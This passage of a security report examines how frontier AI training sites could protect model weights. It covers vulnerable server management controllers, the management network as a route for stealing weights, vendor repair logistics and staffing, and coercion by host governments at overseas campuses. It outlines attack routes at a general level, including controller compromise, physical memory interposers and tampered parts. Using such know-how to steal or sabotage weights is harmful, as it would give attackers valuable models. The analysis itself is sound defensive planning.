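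Other flaws have been more severe. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 flaw in Cisco's server controllers that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and would let an attacker take over an administrator's account. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, with finding a high-severity flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware.

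HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, presented the broadest survey at the Black Hat conference in 2026. According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*, Moore found more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the public internet, 54% of them with at least one critical flaw. Of 126,761 BMCs on internal company networks, nearly 29% had at least one critical flaw. The internal figure matters more for an isolated cluster because it suggests that many operators don't keep up with repairs on controllers that outsiders can't reach directly.

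Lava found nearly 37,000 exposed BMCs in a scan on May 6, 2026. BTW Media reports that two of them were at an unnamed GPU provider, which later secured them. Lava counted only controllers that answered over IPMI, which may be why its total is smaller than Moore's.

### Closing off the out-of-band network

The most useful defense is an out-of-band network with no route to the internet or the company's offices. The management console and its switches would sit inside the secure area, and staff would bring in firmware on disk. This would stop attackers who search the internet for exposed controllers, and it wouldn't interfere with training, because gradients travel over a different network.

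A state could still reach the controllers by tampering with a board before delivery, corrupting a manufacturer's update or recruiting an administrator. It could also break into a server through the training software and attack that server's BMC from the inside. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that reinstalling the server's operating system might not remove the intruder. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server could survive from one customer to the next. A laboratory that took over servers from a shared cloud would therefore have to check or replace the firmware on every controller.

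Isolation from the outside also does not stop an intruder from spreading between controllers. Moore recommends isolating each BMC's network connection rather than sharing a segment among many, and blocking the server's access to its BMC. Switches could allow each of the 104,000 controllers to communicate only with the console. An intruder in one BMC would then have to break into the console to reach the others.

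That makes the console the best target in the building for an attacker. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, software that sets up servers through their BMCs. The flaw let some users who were allowed only to set up a server send commands directly to its controller. A laboratory could limit the damage by requiring two people to approve any command that affects more than a few servers. Thiergart and colleagues already propose dual authorization for operations on protected models and their keys.

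#### The management network as an exit for weights

Management ports are slower than a training link but fast enough for an intruder to steal the weights. At 1 Gbps, a common speed for a BMC port, copying the 4 TB of weights in the 2-trillion-weight example would take about nine hours. One server holds only part of the model, but an intruder could use many ports at once. The weight enclave's cap on outgoing data therefore has to cover the out-of-band network too.

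The cap would limit remote monitoring. If each of the 104,000 controllers sent one kilobyte of readings per minute, they would send about 14 Mbps in total, far above a 1 Mbps cap. The laboratory could keep the full readings inside and send out only summaries and alarms.

Remote control is harder to reconcile with the SL5 draft, although the commands carry little data. An engineer with access to a BMC's remote screen and virtual disks could boot a server from unapproved software, which would defeat the draft's ban on interactive coding and unsigned code inside enclaves. Version 0.1 has no control specific to BMCs. A sensible one would disable those two features during normal operation and let staff turn them on only from inside the building, with a second person present.

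#### Signed firmware and open firmware

A BMC that accepts only signed firmware should reject a malicious update, but the Supermicro case shows that this depends on the software that checks the signature. Some boards add a hardware root of trust, a protected component that verifies firmware before it runs. Ivanov recommends turning this feature on, although the researchers bypassed one of Supermicro's earlier fixes whether the root of trust was on or off. Ivanov also noticed that the company hadn't changed its signing keys after the episode. A state that stole a manufacturer's key could sign its own firmware, and even a perfect signature check would accept it.

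Open firmware gives a laboratory more control. With OpenBMC, a free BMC system whose code is public, a laboratory could remove features it doesn't need and build the rest itself. But public code isn't necessarily secure. TechSpot lists OpenBMC, and systems NVIDIA and H3C derived from it, among the products affected by Moore's findings. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws in September, and IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes another flaw, with a severity of 6.5, that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. Open firmware would help a laboratory most if its own engineers could write and install fixes without waiting for a server maker.

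### Accelerators that shut out their own server

A laboratory could make the weights unreadable to the server instead of trying to make every BMC trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even software with full control of the server can't read that memory. The accelerator would block the server's access before decrypting any incoming data. It would also reject any firmware not signed by its manufacturer, checking signatures against keys the manufacturer put in the hardware.

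With such accelerators, an intruder who controlled a BMC and its server would see only encrypted data. They could still turn the server off or damage it, so the encryption protects against theft much better than against sabotage.

Current hardware doesn't fully provide this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. A compromised BMC may therefore be able to interfere with part of the defense. An intruder might also combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, avoids relying on the main processor and has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations.

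Manufacturers have to design this protection into the chip, so buyers can't add it later. Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to negotiate with manufacturers years ahead, then test a sample of the delivered accelerators to confirm that the isolation works. They leave open whether suitable chips will be available in time. Until such chips are available, BMC security will matter for preventing theft as well as sabotage.

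### Monitoring services that send data out

Accelerator makers also offer software that detects failing hardware, and some of it sends data to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). If a customer chooses to install it, a program on each server streams readings about the GPUs, the server and the network to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says the program can't change a server's settings, and publishes the program's source code so that customers can check what data it collects.

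| NVIDIA software | Main use | Where the data goes | Suitable for an isolated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Monitoring across all of a customer's sites | NVIDIA's cloud | No |
| Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) | Diagnostics on individual servers | Stays with the customer | Yes |
| Mission Control | Running the cluster, including firmware updates | A management system on site | Yes, with the air-gap installation |

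An isolated laboratory that refused Fleet Intelligence would lose some convenience, but it could still monitor its hardware with DCGM, which the service itself uses to collect some of its readings. TechSpot notes that DCGM has no central display and usually needs custom integration. A company with 100,000 accelerators can afford that work. The laboratory would miss warnings based on faults at other customers' sites, so it might take longer to recognize a new kind of failure.

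Fleet Intelligence can also check whether someone has tampered with a GPU. The GPU signs a record of its firmware and settings, and an NVIDIA service compares the record with the expected values. An isolated site would need to bring those values in on disk and run the comparison itself. The extra work is worthwhile because a laboratory defending against a state would want to detect tampered GPUs.

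Like a utility's meter data, the readings would also show when a run started and stopped and how often it failed. A laboratory worried about sabotage might not want another company to hold that record.

### What isolation costs in patch speed

Operators already commonly install AI clusters with isolated management. NVIDIA states in its Mission Control installation guide that most sites using the software are air-gapped, and it recommends the air-gap installation to anyone who hasn't confirmed that they have outbound internet access. "Air-gapped" here seems to mean only that the management software can't download files from the internet. The guide doesn't show that these sites meet a stricter definition, but it shows that operators can install and update a cluster without an internet connection.

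The extra work comes mainly from moving files. NVIDIA's *Installation Overview* says the air-gap method adds three phases, in which staff download the software, transfer it and host it on a local server. NVIDIA's *Pre-Deployment Checklist* warns that looking for missing items once on site will cause significant delays, and at an isolated site one forgotten file could mean another trip with a disk.

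If downloading, screening and carrying in an update took two days (an estimate), the delay would be short compared with the time manufacturers need to fix flaws. Supermicro needed more than a year to repair its signature check. CISA listed the AMI flaw as exploited 106 days after its disclosure. Updates are also less urgent at an isolated site, because an attacker must first get inside. The two days would matter more under the three-day repair period that runZero associates with a newer CISA directive, BOD 26-04.

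The training run itself may delay patches for longer. An operator can often update a BMC while its server keeps working, but new boot firmware normally requires a restart. In October, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported a flaw in boot firmware for which an exploit was already circulating. A laboratory in the middle of a run would have to pause training, update a few servers at a time, or wait, whether or not its management network was isolated.

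Having several sites adds little to the delay. Under the SL5 draft, a laboratory could carry an update into its closed network once, screen it, and send it over encrypted links to every weight enclave. The cap on each enclave applies to outgoing data, so it wouldn't slow incoming firmware.

If a flaw were too dangerous to leave open until a patch arrived, the operator could also switch off the out-of-band network for a few days. Training doesn't use that network, but any safety functions that do, such as leak detection, would need a separate connection. While the network was off, technicians would have to go to each failed server in person.

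## Hardware failures and vendor repairs

Even if a laboratory disconnected every management controller from outside networks, people would still have to enter the building to fix the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs stops because of a fault about every half hour. Restarting the software clears many of these faults, but perhaps 20 a day need a repair, and an ordinary repair can move data, people and parts across the site's boundary.

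### How often training stops

One of the most detailed public records comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, plus 47 planned ones for maintenance and updates. If all the GPUs ran throughout, the rate was:

**419 ÷ (54 days × 16,384 GPUs) = 0.00047 interruptions per GPU per day**

At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour.

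Even very reliable parts can produce frequent failures when there are enough of them. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. With one such link for each of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure would probably come within half an hour. In ordinary training, a single failure can stop every GPU.

Meta has reduced its interruption rate since Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, at eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation caused 35% of the Llama 3 interruptions but only 7% of those in the later job, because Meta fixed specific faults and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. GPU memory was the leading cause in the later job, at 23%.

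There is less evidence on newer chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. That is a slightly higher rate per GPU than Llama 3's, but 17 failures are too few to show that the B200 is less reliable. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a much higher failure rate from Meta, where jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours between failures.

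| Source | GPUs | Reported failures or interruptions | Scaled to 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 29 a day |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 47 a day |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 61 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, for a larger cluster | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80 a day |
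| *TrainMover*, quoting Meta | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | About 300 a day |

Salpekar and colleagues therefore expect almost three times as many failures at 100,000 GPUs as their own measured rate implies, and they don't explain the gap. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an earlier projection of 0.23 hours between failures for 131,072 GPUs. That scales to the same 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, so the two figures may have a common origin.

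The Llama 3 rate is still a reasonable middle estimate for a large cluster, though the true rate could easily be half or double that. Newer chips don't necessarily fail less often. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which uncorrectable memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often per H100 as per older A100, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

### Restarts and repairs

Training can stop even when no part is broken. A memory error can crash one program but leave the GPU usable, and a network link can drop out briefly. Kim and colleagues separate failures like these, after which training can resume on the same hardware, from those that require someone to reset, repair or replace something.

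Estimates of how many failures a restart can fix vary widely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. A plain restart fixed 22.7% of failures, removing a machine fixed 32.5%, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9.2%. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts could fix 73% of failures.

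ByteDance's engineers would rather remove several suspect machines at once than leave thousands of GPUs idle while they look for the faulty one, so some of the machines they remove are not broken. In one case they removed six machines and found, after days of testing, that two had defective GPU cores.

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of the servers in one cluster crashed each month, and 5% at worst. Faulty GPU boards were a main cause. The vendor usually had to fix or replace these, while IBM's own staff could replace main memory modules. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers, so at the same rates 8 to 21 servers would crash each day.

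Other figures give a similar range. If a third of interruptions led to a repair, roughly the share that led ByteDance to remove machines, the 29 to 80 interruptions a day in the table would mean about 10 to 27 repairs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes reducing the daily hardware failure rate in a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1% by addressing recurring faults. If that rate counts servers, 0.1% would mean about 12 failures a day at the scale considered here. The estimates below assume 20 repairs a day, toward the high end, because fans, power supplies and other parts can fail without stopping the run.

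Hardware fails much more often when a cluster is new. Imbue, an AI company, found that about 10% of the machines in its new cluster failed to boot, mostly for physical reasons, and describes this as typical. At that rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 1,250 faulty machines. Vendors can fix them before any weights arrive, so a dishonest technician would have no model to steal. The technician could still plant something to use later, so the laboratory would have to inspect the machines before it started training.

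### What crosses the boundary

One of Lablup's GPUs failed without ever producing the error code that operators normally watch for. When a row of a GPU's memory becomes unreliable, the GPU can switch to a spare row. This one replaced a few rows at first, then more than 200 in about a week, and eventually 254. Staff replaced the GPU when its server could no longer detect it. NVIDIA and four other organizations share the cluster's monitoring data, so information about the hardware reaches several companies before anyone orders a repair.

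An isolated laboratory would have to change almost every stage of such a repair.

| Stage | What may cross the boundary | How to keep it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Readings sent to the vendor | Monitor the hardware locally |
| Diagnosis | Remote access for vendor engineers | Run the vendor's tests on site |
| Support request | Logs and serial numbers | Send only a short report that staff have read |
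| Repair | A technician with tools and a laptop | Use cleared staff and tools that never leave |
| Replacement | A new part | Stock parts before the run |
| Disposal | The failed part, returned to its maker | Store or destroy it on site |
| Checks on the spare | Firmware and reference values from the maker | Bring them in on disk and compare locally |

#### Local diagnosis

Large operators already diagnose most faults on site. A Meta tool collects data from every GPU in a job every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies which server is holding up the others. The servers store this data temporarily in their own memory. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool on about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. ByteDance runs NVIDIA's diagnostic software on suspect machines, then tests the connections inside each machine and between neighboring machines.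 A laboratory could bring such software in on disk.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, is much harder to trace. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, this or other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights jumped by more than 10 million.

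A saboteur could cause the same symptoms, for example by supplying a chip that occasionally miscalculates. An isolated lab would therefore want to examine such a chip itself rather than just send it back to the manufacturer.

Some problems require help from several companies. When Lablup and its partners expanded a job to 60 servers, it took more than eight hours to start, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major issue. Engineers from the companies responsible for the model, the cluster software, the hardware and the storage compared their data and found that the servers were overwhelming the storage system with small requests. Their fixes cut the startup time to less than eight minutes. An isolated laboratory would have to employ people with the same knowledge, bring the vendors' engineers inside, or carry logs out to them.

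A log with an error code, a part number and a few temperatures reveals little, and a person can read all of it before it leaves. But a full copy of a GPU's memory may contain model weights. Each of Lablup's GPUs has 192 gigabytes of memory, so 21 copies could hold all the weights in the 2-trillion-weight example. The laboratory could let out only short reports in a fixed format and keep all memory copies inside.

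### Escorts and in-house technicians

The draft SL5 standard makes each repair labor-intensive because it requires two people to be present and vendors to be escorted. Thiergart and colleagues also ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing, so a technician who got stuck could not show the fault to a specialist at headquarters by video.

The number of cleared staff needed for repairs depends on a few assumptions:

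- The cluster needs 20 repairs a day.
- Each takes two hours in the secure area, including entry and testing.
- Two cleared people attend every repair.
- Each of them works 1,800 hours a year and spends 60% of that time on repairs.

**staff = 20 repairs × 2 hours × 2 people × 365 days ÷ (1,800 hours × 0.6) = 27**

If each cleared staff member cost $300,000 a year, including vetting, the total would be about $8 million a year. A one-gigawatt site filled with 140-kilowatt NVIDIA racks, each holding 72 accelerators, would have about 510,000 accelerators. At the same repair rate, it would need about 140 cleared staff, costing roughly $42 million a year.

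The rule about presence could increase the number of staff needed. If every hall must have two cleared people inside even when nothing needs fixing, each hall needs about ten employees to cover both posts around the clock. These employees could do some of the repairs, but a campus with many small halls would still need more staff than one with a few large halls.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories already repair classified machines such as El Capitan. Their staffing records and vendor contracts would give a better estimate than these assumed figures.

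#### Replacing the vendor's technician

Since two cleared people have to attend every repair, the laboratory could train them to do the work themselves. The number of cleared staff would stay the same, and the vendor's technician would no longer have to enter the secure area. Training would also make the pair better guards, because an escort who doesn't understand the hardware may watch someone install a malicious part without noticing.

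Some repairs still need the manufacturer's skills and tools, as repairs to IBM's GPU boards did. The laboratory's own staff could replace the whole server with a working one, remove the faulty server's drives and any other part that keeps data without power, and then take it to a repair room outside the secure area. The vendor's technicians could work on it there without access to the weights or the training network. The laboratory would have to treat the repaired server as a new delivery and inspect it before letting it back in.

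Vendor employees could also work at the site permanently after passing the same vetting as the laboratory's staff. This would suit equipment that fails often and is hard to diagnose. But these employees would still work for the vendor, which an intelligence service might infiltrate or pressure. They might also fall under the host country's laws if the site is abroad.

Clearing more people creates its own risk. The draft reserves its highest clearance for roles such as custodian of the weights, and requires the laboratory to vet the people in them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be good enough against a state. If the laboratory gave 140 repair staff this clearance, a foreign service would have 140 more people to try to recruit. Limiting each repair team to one hall, and giving it no passwords to the training system, would reduce what a recruit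 could steal.

### Spare machines and parts

A standby server lets training resume before anyone repairs the broken one. Wan and colleagues use the chance that a given machine fails in a day to calculate how many standbys ByteDance needs. They assume machines fail independently, and they keep enough standbys to cover demand 99% of the time.

The same method shows how slower repairs would affect an isolated site with 12,500 servers and 20 repairs a day.

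| Time until a failed server returns to service | Servers out of service on average | Standbys needed | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 31 | 0.25% |
| 1 week | 140 | 168 | 1.3% |
| 2 weeks | 280 | 320 | 2.6% |

If security checks lengthened the average repair from a day to a week, the laboratory would need 137 more standby servers. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost about $41 million, or 1.1% of the price of the cluster. Small clusters keep a larger share of their servers in reserve. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 servers in use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a cluster that had four spares for 60 and hardware problems almost every week.

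A laboratory could also buy all the parts for a run in advance. A 100-day run with 20 repairs a day would need about 2,000 parts, plus extras in case more parts fail than expected or different kinds fail. The site would then need no routine hardware deliveries during the run. A spy at the vendor also couldn't prepare a tampered part for a particular repair, because the vendor wouldn't know when or where the laboratory would use it.

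The main drawback of storing parts is that their firmware may have known flaws by the time staff install them, so each part might need an update on an isolated test bench first. Parts bought in a large order from one production batch could also share a defect.

#### Checking a spare

Thiergart and colleagues recommend physically inspecting critical parts before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. X-raying 2,000 parts would be slow, but the laboratory would have months to do it if it bought the parts early. Staff could also check each part's signed firmware record against the manufacturer's values.

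Meta's method for finding chips that miscalculate could serve as a further test. Its engineers run the same short training job on different servers, with settings that should make every result identical, and look for servers whose results differ. Running this job on each spare would catch faulty chips and clumsy sabotage, but not a chip designed to behave normally until it received a signal.

#### Returning or destroying failed parts

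Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no rules for maintenance or for disposing of failed parts, though later versions are meant to build on existing government standards. The risk from a failed part depends on its type. GPU memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a failed GPU is unlikely to carry any weights out. It may still hold firmware and the secret key that proves its identity, so the laboratory should stop accepting that key before the GPU leaves.

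Drives are more dangerous because they keep their data, which may include parts of a checkpoint. At Meta, a firmware bug left some drives in read-only mode. Staff can't overwrite a drive in that state, so it is safest to destroy it. Encrypting every drive from the start would protect the data if one left the site by mistake. Some server makers already sell support plans that let customers keep failed drives.

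Destroying accelerators is much more expensive. Suppose half of the 20 daily repairs each involve replacing one accelerator, at an assumed price of $30,000. Over 100 days the laboratory would destroy 1,000 of them, worth $30 million. If it destroyed the whole eight-GPU board each time, the loss would be $240 million. It could avoid most of this loss by locking failed accelerators in a storeroom until the model was no longer worth stealing, and then returning them. The manufacturer would have to agree in advance to supply replacements without getting the old parts back promptly.

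### Money and lost training time

Failures waste a lot of training time on any large cluster, isolated or not. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to useful training. Their method restarts only the group of GPUs containing the fault while the others continue. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

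Isolation adds little to these delays. Much of the time goes to finding replacement machines, loading the software and reconnecting the GPUs, all of which happens inside the cluster. Reconnecting alone took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Escorts and inspections slow the repair of the broken server, but a standby has already taken its place, so isolation mainly adds expense as long as standbys are available.

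Idle time is expensive compared with repair staff. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, stopping a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $200,000 an hour, so about 40 hours of downtime costs as much as a year's pay for the 27 cleared repair staff. This is a strong reason to have plenty of staff and standbys.

Isolation can delay training when a fault stops the whole run and nobody on site can explain it. If security checks delayed an outside expert by a day, the idle GPUs would cost $4.8 million. A laboratory could reduce this risk by vetting a few engineers from its chip, network and storage suppliers before the run began, even if it rarely called on them.

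## Training sites in foreign countries

At a site abroad, even vetted repair staff need the host government's permission to enter the country. That government also controls the police, the power lines and the ground the fiber runs through. A laboratory could therefore disconnect the site from every outside network and still be unable to stop the host government from gaining access to it.

No developer has announced a frontier training run at any of the large overseas campuses described below. But at least one campus should be big enough for such a run within a few years, and its future user has not ruled out training there.

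### The main projects in late 2026

The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the one-gigawatt first phase, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the site's current power as zero and projects 200 megawatts in December 2026 and one gigawatt in January 2028. Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is a year old, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) also gave 2026 for the first 200 megawatts. At one gigawatt, the cluster would have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, compared with 1.2 million at Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites combined in mid-2026.

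Official descriptions suggest that the site is mainly for running finished models. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, promises "low latency inferencing", or answering users with little delay. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the wider campus as a base for serving people within 3,200 kilometers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also emphasizes regional service, but it describes Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world" and does not rule out training.

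Saudi Arabia's projects are smaller so far. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus in Neom, a development zone on the Red Sea. It is working with the developer DataVolt, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The campus's first customer is the cloud company Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt wants to sell computing abroad.

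Humain also plans up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with NVIDIA. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 GPUs, so this customer would get roughly 16,000. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 older chips, but a 2026 frontier run needs far more.

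In Norway, the cloud company Nscale and the industrial group Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik in 2025, with OpenAI as its first prospective customer. Microsoft later agreed to rent capacity there. In India, Google announced a gigawatt-scale hub in Visakhapatnam in 2025, and OpenAI agreed in 2026 to use a Tata data center that would start at 100 megawatts. All three figures are for planned capacity.

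| Site | Planned size | Status | Owner or builder | Operator or user | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 0 MW running, 200 MW due in December 2026 | G42, which probably owns the chips | OpenAI and Oracle | Serving models, with training not excluded |
| Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | Humain and DataVolt | Nebius | Undisclosed |
| Humain's NVIDIA expansion | 84 MW | Installation planned from late 2026 | Humain | Includes an unnamed US customer | Undisclosed |
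| Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | 100 MW, expandable to 200 MW | Humain is seeking a builder | Humain | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | Announced in 2025 | Nscale and Aker | Microsoft, with OpenAI in the first plan | No frontier training announced |
| Visakhapatnam, India | About 1 GW | Announced in 2025 | Google and Indian partners | Google | No frontier training announced |
| Tata site, India | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | Announced in 2026 | Tata | OpenAI | Mainly serving models in India |

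The Riyadh details come from MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

A site that only serves models still needs a full copy of each model's weights, so limiting a foreign site to inference doesn't protect those models from the host country. The laboratory can, however, choose which models to send there.

### War damage in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. Cloud companies usually spread their services over several data centers so that customers can switch if one fails. This works for fires and power cuts, which seldom affect two sites at once, but an enemy can deliberately attack several.

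A training run would be even harder to move to another site, because few companies keep a spare frontier cluster. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for six months would cost about $880 million. The laboratory could resume elsewhere only if it had already taken a recent checkpoint out of the country. An isolated site would also depend on vetted technicians staying in a war zone, and the only technicians left might be the host country's own citizens.

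Stargate UAE is a possible target. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the site and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been attacked during the war.

According to The Straits Times, the UAE will probably keep the first phase where it is and spread the rest of the campus across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

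Spreading the computing across several sites makes it harder to destroy but also harder to isolate. A training run across the new sites would need fast links through land the UAE controls, whereas a run on the original campus could have kept its cables inside one perimeter. Underground halls have fewer entrances to guard, but the UAE's contractors would probably dig them.

### What a host government can do

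A host government can change the law or send the police to gain access to a training site, while a remote attacker has to find a weakness in the site's defenses. India's Information Technology Act lets the government order people in charge of a computer to help decrypt its data, and those who refuse face up to seven years in prison. Friendly democracies use such powers too. In early 2025, news organizations reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

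The host government can also pressure individual employees, who may have families in the country or need its permission to leave. The draft SL5 standard's two-person rule is much weaker against a government that can compel both people.

A host that controls construction can hide equipment in a data center years before any weights arrive. In the 1980s, US officials found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States eventually removed the top floors and rebuilt them with American workers and materials. If a host hid equipment in a data center's walls or cable ducts, the laboratory might need an equally drastic fix. At Stargate UAE, G42 is the site's builder and the likely owner of its chips, and the UAE's national security adviser controls G42.

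A host can also influence the telecommunications companies that carry a site's traffic. In 2009, the Emirati carrier Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers an update that contained surveillance software. The encryption described earlier should protect a training link from a hostile carrier, but the host can still cut the link. It can also cut the site's power, and a shortage would give it a reason to. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

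Finally, a host could give a third state access by hiring its engineers, buying its network equipment, or trading it a stolen copy of the weights. The laboratory would therefore need to consider the host's future alliances as well as its present intentions.

### Technical defenses against the host

A US company can operate the site itself and hire its own guards. That would stop casual access by the landlord and make a secret visit harder to arrange. But the guards need the host country's permission to work and can't lawfully fight its police. They can delay a raid by a few minutes, which helps only if the laboratory can erase sensitive data in that time.

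#### Encrypted memory

Encrypted memory is much weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, then used those keys to undermine checks on NVIDIA's protected GPU computing.

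The researchers needed hands-on access to the server, which a host government can get. US rules now let UAE government agencies import advanced chips without a license, so Emirati specialists could also rehearse an attack on the same chip models. A better chip design might still prevent such an attack, because the memory inside a GPU package is much harder to probe than ordinary memory modules. The self-protecting accelerators that the SL5 draft calls for are therefore especially important abroad.

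#### Keys held in another country

A laboratory could keep its decryption keys in its home country and release them only to servers that prove they are running approved software. Drives seized from the site would then be unreadable. But the weights must be decrypted inside the chips during training, so a host that wanted them would keep the power on and attack the running machines. The host might also extract secrets from one server and use them to make a compromised server look genuine, and the laboratory would then send that server the keys.

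This arrangement needs a live two-way connection, which rules out a strict air gap, but it sends little data. If each server's proof were 10 kilobytes (an assumed figure), restarting all 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster would require 125 megabytes, or about 17 minutes at a cap of 1 Mbps. A closed network could carry this traffic, but the host country could interrupt training by cutting the fiber. With 20 repairs a day, a replacement server would need a key about every 70 minutes.

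Keeping the keys on site, in hardware that erases them if someone opens it, removes the live link. It also puts both the keys and the encrypted data within the host's reach.

#### Remote shutdown

The host can block a shutdown command sent from abroad, so it is safer to design the chips to stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. The laboratory could issue signed, time-limited permits, and the chips would erase the keys and weights in their memory when the last permit expired.

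Permits could enter through a data diode or on disk, so this defense is compatible with an air gap. Their duration is hard to choose, because a one-day permit would leave the host with running machines for up to a day, while a 10-minute permit would stop the run whenever the link was down for more than 10 minutes. If no data left the site, the laboratory would have to rely on telephone calls and staff reports to decide whether to issue the next permit, and the host could fake or coerce these.

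Stopping a run would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint, because the encrypted checkpoints would still be on the site's drives. But current AI clusters don't come with such a system, and NVIDIA has argued publicly against building kill switches into chips, partly because attackers might take control of them.

#### Tamper detection

Sensors can detect someone opening a rack or moving a server. If the sensors erase the keys locally, they need no outside connection and can act faster than guards. They would work well against a single technician or a hurried raid, but a host with years to prepare could study them and find a way past, or set off so many false alarms that tired staff turn the sensors off.

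Erasing keys also does nothing about copies the host has already made. Tamper detection therefore has to catch the first successful attempt, and the laboratory could not tell if an attempt had gone undetected.

### Protection by treaty

Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg, under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent. People call the site a data embassy because it has protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission.

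A similar treaty could protect an AI site from lawful searches and seizures, which technical defenses can't do. It would probably have to be between governments, because a private company has no diplomatic status of its own. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments keep data centers in the kingdom under their own laws and extend some of the same protection to private operators and their customers.

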